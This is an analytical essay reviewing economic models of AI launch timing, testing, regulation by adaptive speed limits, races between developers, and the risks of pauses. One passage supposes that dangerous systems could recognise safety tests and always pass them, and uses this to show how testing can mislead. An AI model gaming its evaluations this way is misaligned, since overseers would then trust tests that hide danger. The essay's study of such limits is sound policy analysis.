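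| None | 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| 5 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.4% |
| 10 years | 10% | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 5% | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 20 years | 10% | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

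The pauses without tests are sometimes longer than those he found earlier for a known 50 percent risk, although the average risk is the same. These pauses without tests match a planner who is not averse to risk and expects life after launch to be no better than now, but his appendix describes a risk-averse planner.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause. In the second row, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk at launch, because researchers no longer hold back systems that keep passing tests.

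Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to infrequent, insensitive tests. A system that starts at 50 percent risk has a 41 percent chance of passing both of the first two tests. In the first scenario, the third test comes after 1.7 years, the fourth after six and the fifth after about 17. Better tests would also add little, because knowing the exact risk from the start would raise expected value in that scenario by only about 6 percent, and two crude tests already provide more than half of that gain. After 20 years of earlier research, the risk is usually low enough that test results hardly affect the decision. Bostrom also mentions that tests can show researchers what to fix, but the model leaves out this benefit.

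### Learning with time and learning from use

In Bostrom's model, people learn about a system before they deploy it. Acemoglu and Lensman apply a similar idea to a technology that spreads through the economy one sector at a time. Its productivity grows faster than the old technology's, but it may have very harmful uses. If it does, a disaster eventually reveals them, and some of the sectors already using the technology cannot switch back.

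A sector should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly hazard of the disaster if the technology is dangerous, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is one half. Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly, to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40.

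If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, the first sectors should switch after 18 years and the last after a little over 40. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but the last only after almost 60.

Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology can spread more slowly. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the lasting loss is larger. And when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. The result holds only if the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. For smaller harms, faster growth speeds up adoption.

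Part of the long wait comes from assuming that the two technologies start out equally productive, which leaves little to gain from switching early. If the new technology started out 50 percent more productive, full adoption would take about 29 years in the slower-growth case, but still about 56 years in the faster-growth case.

In this model, society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans objects to that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He argues that laboratory tests may work for a drug, but some harms from AI depend on how people respond to it and appear only once people use it.

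His model has two periods. Suppose using AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 3. Without learning, society should use it only if the chance of harm is below a third. Now suppose that full use in the first period would reveal any harm, that society could then stop, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. At a 40 percent chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, but the second has an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Trying the technology is worthwhile up to a 49 percent chance of harm. (The formula in the January 2024 draft has a sign error and would give 90 percent.)

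If society can expand its use of AI but never reduce it, a partial rollout becomes the best first step for both optimists and pessimists when they can learn from it. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the possibility of learning lowers the best initial level of use from 100 percent to 59 percent. With a 35 percent chance, it raises that level from zero to 46 percent.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. He makes a good case for releasing systems whose damage people can survive and correct. His argument does not apply to a launch that might kill everyone, because if it did, nobody would be left to use what was learned. People could still learn from using weaker systems early if those systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones.

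### When the firm knows more and cares less

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm may learn from each increase in scale or from the passage of time. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what the firm will learn. The firm is also more willing to take risks than society is, either because other people bear part of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

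The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and adjusts the cap as its own information changes. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and decides for itself how far to scale up.

The first theorem shows that no other system of taxes, subsidies or limits gives society a better worst-case result, where the worst case covers anything the firm might learn and any of the described differences between its preferences and society's. The second shows that, if there are finitely many levels of technology, this is the only time-consistent policy that achieves that worst-case result. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point at which some other policy would clearly be better from then on.

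A small example shows why a cap works. Suppose scaling up brings a gain of 1 to both society and the firm if the technology is safe. If it is dangerous, society loses 4 but the firm loses only 1. Society wants to go ahead when the chance of danger is below 20 percent, and the firm when it is below 50 percent. If the firm privately puts the chance at 30 percent, it keeps scaling up until the cap stops it. If the firm stops before reaching the cap, it may have learned that the chance is above 50 percent, in which case society would want it to stop too. It may also be holding back because it expects to learn more soon, and society gains from that caution as well.

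In the worst case, therefore, the firm knows no more than the regulator, and the cap does as well as direct control. But the cap sometimes makes society miss good opportunities. If the firm has sound private evidence that the chance of danger is 5 percent, but the regulator still puts it at 30 percent, the cap blocks progress that both would want if they shared that evidence.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), reached a related result for a firm that learns only by developing the technology further. In the basic version of its model, the regulator learns nothing and also values tax revenue. The best policy is a fixed entry fee and a hard quota on development. Because the fee doesn't rise with further development, it gives a firm that gets bad news no reason to stop too early or too late. The quota stops a firm that is too optimistic.

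A tax on each unit of development does not give the same protection. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe a firm that takes each stretch without a disaster as a sign of safety and stays just confident enough to continue, while society, with the same evidence, would prefer to stop. In their model, the resulting harm has no upper limit. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its beliefs change. The 2026 paper adds learning from the passage of time, so the cap applies to each date and there is no entry fee. According to the paper, the speed limit remains the best policy if society can also use the extra time to make a dangerous technology safe.

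### Whether warnings come in time

All of these models depend on people discovering the danger while they can still respond. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn of the danger from the disaster itself, which society survives. A disaster caused by superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it, so the evidence would have to come from tests or from accidents with weaker systems.

Years without an accident are less reassuring if some dangers give no warning. Suppose such dangers account for half of the initial 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. Forty years without an accident then lower the total chance only to about 12 percent, rather than 3.3 percent. Tests can also fail to reveal danger. If the three riskiest kinds of system in Bostrom's model could recognise the first test and always pass it, the average risk after a pass would be 41 percent, slightly higher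 than before the test.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems was premature. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that scaling has taught people a great deal. This is reasonable evidence about the systems people have used so far, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence if the worst dangers appear only at higher levels of capability.

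The value of testing also depends on whether decision-makers act on the results, and Bostrom calls their willingness and ability to do so crucial. In the example at the start, testing and then redesigning a dangerous system gave an average of 1,113 years. If decision-makers ignored half of the bad results and launched anyway, the average would fall to about 900, below the 990 from a fixed ten-year redesign with no test. Testing gives a higher average than the fixed redesign only if they act on at least 71 percent of the bad results. This comparison somewhat favors the fixed redesign, since people who ignore a failed test might not wait ten years either.

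An adaptive speed limit depends on the regulator in the same way. The cap changes only in response to what the regulator knows, so a warning known only to the firm does not lower it. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that governments may fail to act even when they should. Their second theorem covers a regulator who might be tempted to abandon the policy later, but it assumes that the regulator wants what is best for society and can enforce the cap.

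## Rivals, deadlines and pauses that fail

A speed limit applies only to the firms that a regulator controls. If a careful developer waits, a developer elsewhere that is less careful about safety might still launch early.

How far this should shorten the delay depends on how much more dangerous the rival's launch would be. In the survival model, with a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year and a background extinction hazard of 0.1 percent, the best delay for humanity was 29 years. Suppose a rival has a yearly chance c of launching first, at a catastrophe probability p_R. It is then best to launch when

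r × p(t) = b × (1 − p(t)) + c × (p_R − p(t))

The left side is the gain from another year of safety work. The last term is new: the chance that the rival launches during the year, multiplied by the extra danger of its launch. Solving for p(t) gives

p* = (b + c × p_R)/(b + c + r)

If the rival would launch at the same risk as the careful developer, the last term is zero and the best plan is still to wait 29 years, although the rival may well launch before then. The next table gives the best delay in years when the rival's risk is higher and does not fall.

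| Yearly chance that the rival launches | Rival's risk 20% | Rival's risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 6.4 | 0 |
| 25% | 3.2 | 0 |

If a rival has a 10 percent chance each year of launching an AI that carries a 20 percent risk of human extinction, humanity's chance of survival is 80 percent if the careful developer launches now and about 85 percent if it plans to wait 6.4 years. Planning to wait 29 years is hardly better than launching now, because the rival would almost certainly launch first. If an agreement stopped the rival, the 29-year wait would raise the chance of survival to 96 percent. On these figures, restraining the rival adds about 11 percentage points, roughly twice the 5 points gained by choosing the best launch date alone.

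### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Gan treats the rival more simply, as a deadline. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A regulator might therefore promise that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late. It might also promise a limit on the combined hazard from three companies, which Gan sets at 4.92 percent a month. In his 18-month scenario, a lab at full speed exceeds that limit after about 13 months.

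Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on safety productivity:

- Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
- If the lab put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments. The whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months.
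- Development may last 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. Productivity must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value.

If productivity might be lower than that, no rule can guarantee that both promises are kept. Making either promise stricter raises the minimum productivity required. Halving the ceiling adds 2.9 months of research and raises the minimum to 0.67 of the fitted value. Cutting the permitted delay to six months raises it to 0.72, and extending the delay to two years lowers it to 0.41.

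Meeting the minimum isn't enough in practice, because the minimum assumes that the lab does nothing but safety research for 30 months and still builds the final model. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy and finds one that relies on the growth of computing power. For the first year, the lab leaves its models as they are and puts everything into safety research, while its computing power quadruples. The lab can then repeat the full-speed path of development exactly, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

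This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It needs more than the minimum productivity mainly because training stronger models adds its own danger, which doubles the final hazard and requires one more halving. At 0.69 of the fitted value, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent for a lab at full speed. At the fitted value, the risks are 2 percent and 75 percent. Gan compares the 8 percent with the 75 percent, although the two figures assume different productivities.

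Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss is this small only because services grow so fast afterwards. A company would probably not accept this unless its competitors had to do the same. If the regulator knows that productivity is at least the fitted value, a milder version is enough. The lab then does only safety research for 7.5 months, customers lose 4.1 percent of five-year value, and the risk is 8 percent.

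The guarantee also depends on early safety knowledge protecting later models. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as models improve, the policy needs research to be more productive than the fitted value. A regulator who insists on the ceiling when research turns out to be weak will miss the deadline by a wide margin. In Gan's simulations, the ceiling rule causes a delay of 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

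A monthly ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk either. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. This calculation leaves out any danger the rival creates while it catches up.

### Why firms race when they expect to lose

A rival's speed depends partly on what everyone else does. Suppose two firms would each gain 1 from winning a race to AGI and lose 5 in a catastrophe, whoever caused it, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent. Winning is worth 0.8 − 1, or −0.2, so both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm races, the other can expect −1 if it drops out, because it still bears the risk and can't win the prize. It can expect −0.6 if it races with an even chance of winning, so it races too.

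In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, this trap appears once the number of firms passes a critical level. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical level they also make it safer, because firms spend part of them on safety, but above it they make it more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

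The school's account also explains why a firm might ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. A firm that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors, but a rule that slows everyone removes the pressure to cut corners. A firm may still gain by committing to caution if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect.

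Firms in that model choose once and for all, but real firms can watch each other and respond, which may make restraint easier. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from that exchange and model two firms that can each stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows the other will follow. If each learns slowly enough that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster.

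If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Faster monitoring does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

In a second model, firms can also slow down or resume. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible development. Disaster can strike only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits at the rate α and lowers its rival's at the rate β. If the hazard λ is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety, two cut-offs determine what happens:

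- When λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety. Racing together adds more to each firm's profits than the hazard takes away.
- When λ is above (1 − g)α, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. A leader would rather slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.
- In between, both racing and restraint can sustain themselves, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

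Suppose safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, α is 10 percent a year and β is 6 percent. The cut-offs are then 2 and 5 percent a year. A hazard of 1 percent a year would not hold the firms back, although it adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster over 30 years. The firms in this model care only about lost profits, so they accept far more danger than the public should. Faster-growing profits raise both cut-offs, and faster safety progress lowers them.

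Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, especially near the lower cut-off. In the same example, with a 5 percent discount rate and a hazard of 2.1 percent, restraint holds only if a firm's hidden progress is discovered within about 13 months. At a hazard of 3 percent, restraint can hold even if discovery takes almost 12 years, because racing is much less attractive, even with a head start.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that a higher shared risk makes racing more likely. The conclusions differ because of what happens to the loser. Fudenberg and Koh's second firm stays in business and so has something to protect, whereas in *Strategic Preemption* a nation that comes second is doomed anyway, so even a slim chance of surviving as the winner is better than none. Which model fits depends on how each side sees defeat, and governments that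 regard AI as decisive in war may see it much as *Strategic Preemption* assumes. In that case, diplomacy that made second place tolerable would improve safety more than further warnings about the risk.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A laboratory game can't show what a government or a company would do, but the result suggests that a pause by the leader may not make a rival that is trying to catch up more cautious.

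### A pause that never ends

An agreement strong enough to hold back every rival creates a different problem, because it might also prevent a launch that had become safe enough. Suppose that in each year of a pause there is a chance q that it becomes permanent. The survival model counts only whether humanity reaches a safe future through a launch, so a permanent pause is as bad as extinction, and q simply adds to the background hazard:

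p* = (b + q)/(b + q + r)

In the 29-year example, a q of 0.1 percent a year cuts the best delay to 22 years, and 0.3 percent cuts it to 16. At 1 percent, the best delay is about 7 years, and the risk at launch is 9.5 percent instead of 0.9 percent. At 2 percent, the best delay is less than two years.

These large effects depend on treating a world without superintelligence as worthless. If such a world had half the value of a future with a successful launch, a q of 1 percent would cut the delay only to about 13 years, or to about 23 if it had 90 percent of the value. People now alive should also worry less about a permanent pause, since they already face a larger hazard. In the standard lifespan example, a 1 percent chance a year of a permanent pause shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 6.9.

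The danger that a pause becomes permanent may also not build up year by year. If a pause is likely to become permanent because of how governments set it up, most of the risk comes at the start, as a step risk. A step risk affects whether to pause but not for how long. In the survival example, a 29-year pause is better than an immediate launch as long as its one-off chance of becoming permanent is below about 17 percent.

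Nobody has a good estimate of q. One reason to fear that it is high is that the easiest pause to agree on may have no procedure for ending it. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that simply halting progress is easier to arrange than a system that also allows safety research and approves the next step. Under such a system, countries would have to judge each other's models, perhaps without wanting to share how they work. Nuclear power is a possible precedent, since some countries gave it up or stopped building new plants over dangers that supporters considered manageable. Even people who call for a halt may not want a permanent one. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

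There are also good reasons to expect a pause to break down long before it becomes permanent. The benefits of launching would keep tempting every government and company, and a single defector could defeat the ban by launching. Carlsmith adds that research on better algorithms is much harder to police than large stocks of chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the agreement can do more, so the pause becomes harder to enforce.

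A stricter agreement makes it less likely that a rival launches first but more likely that the pause never ends. Both risks shorten the best delay in the formulas, so a planner who expects stricter enforcement to lower the rival risk, c, also has to estimate how much it raises the risk of a permanent pause, q.

### Other ways a pause can do harm

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. One danger he lists is a surge of accumulated computing power, which would be especially large after a long international pause. The AI Futures Project worries that this surge could make development extremely fast once the pause ended. An agreement to pause could reduce this danger by limiting chip production as well as chip use.

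Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, worries most that international restraint would concentrate power in whoever ran the remaining AI development, or would give authoritarian governments an advantage. A clumsy pause might also cause a political backlash without making AI any safer. He still thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain AI development considerably, and wants governments to build the ability to do so even if they don't use it yet.

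Five years of safety work that cuts risk by 10 percent a year, for example, would lower a 20 percent risk to about 12 percent. But if the pause might instead hand the lead to a developer who launches at a risk of 40 percent, it reduces the total risk only when the chance of this happening is below about 29 percent. If a pause that came too early discredited the idea of pausing, people might also refuse the later, short pause before launch that Bostrom's model usually recommends.

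### What companies proposed and did in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

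At the end of November, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve future models. Anthropic committed to trying a 14-day version. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible.

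The waiting period would delay advanced AI by much less than a year. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI development and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement.

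If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, 126 days of it would lower a 20 percent risk only to 19.3 percent. In Gan's scenario, research reduces risk much faster, and a complete stop of the same length at the start would lower the risk from 75 to about 62 percent. But a waiting period only slows development. It works by making labs do research with older models, and that kind of rule did poorly in Gan's comparison.

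The main benefit of a delay may be time for testing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company register each version of a model with an auditor and use it only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. More capable models may need longer tests, because some faults appear only over long tasks or when many copies work together.

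Delaying a single training run gains even less time. Anthropic put one off by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimates that this postponed dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Lifland mainly objects to the scale of the plan. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing with confidence how to align superintelligence, and thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as the United States needed to go to keep its lead.

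Much of this disagreement is about the rate of safety progress. Two extra years would halve the risk only if safety work removed about 29 percent of the remaining risk each year. Even at that rate, with a starting risk of 20 percent, the best delay is about three years if the goal is the life expectancy of people now alive, and 12 years if the goal is humanity's survival. Both delays are several times longer than the AI Futures Project's estimate of America's lead, so a country that wanted to wait that long would need its rival's agreement.
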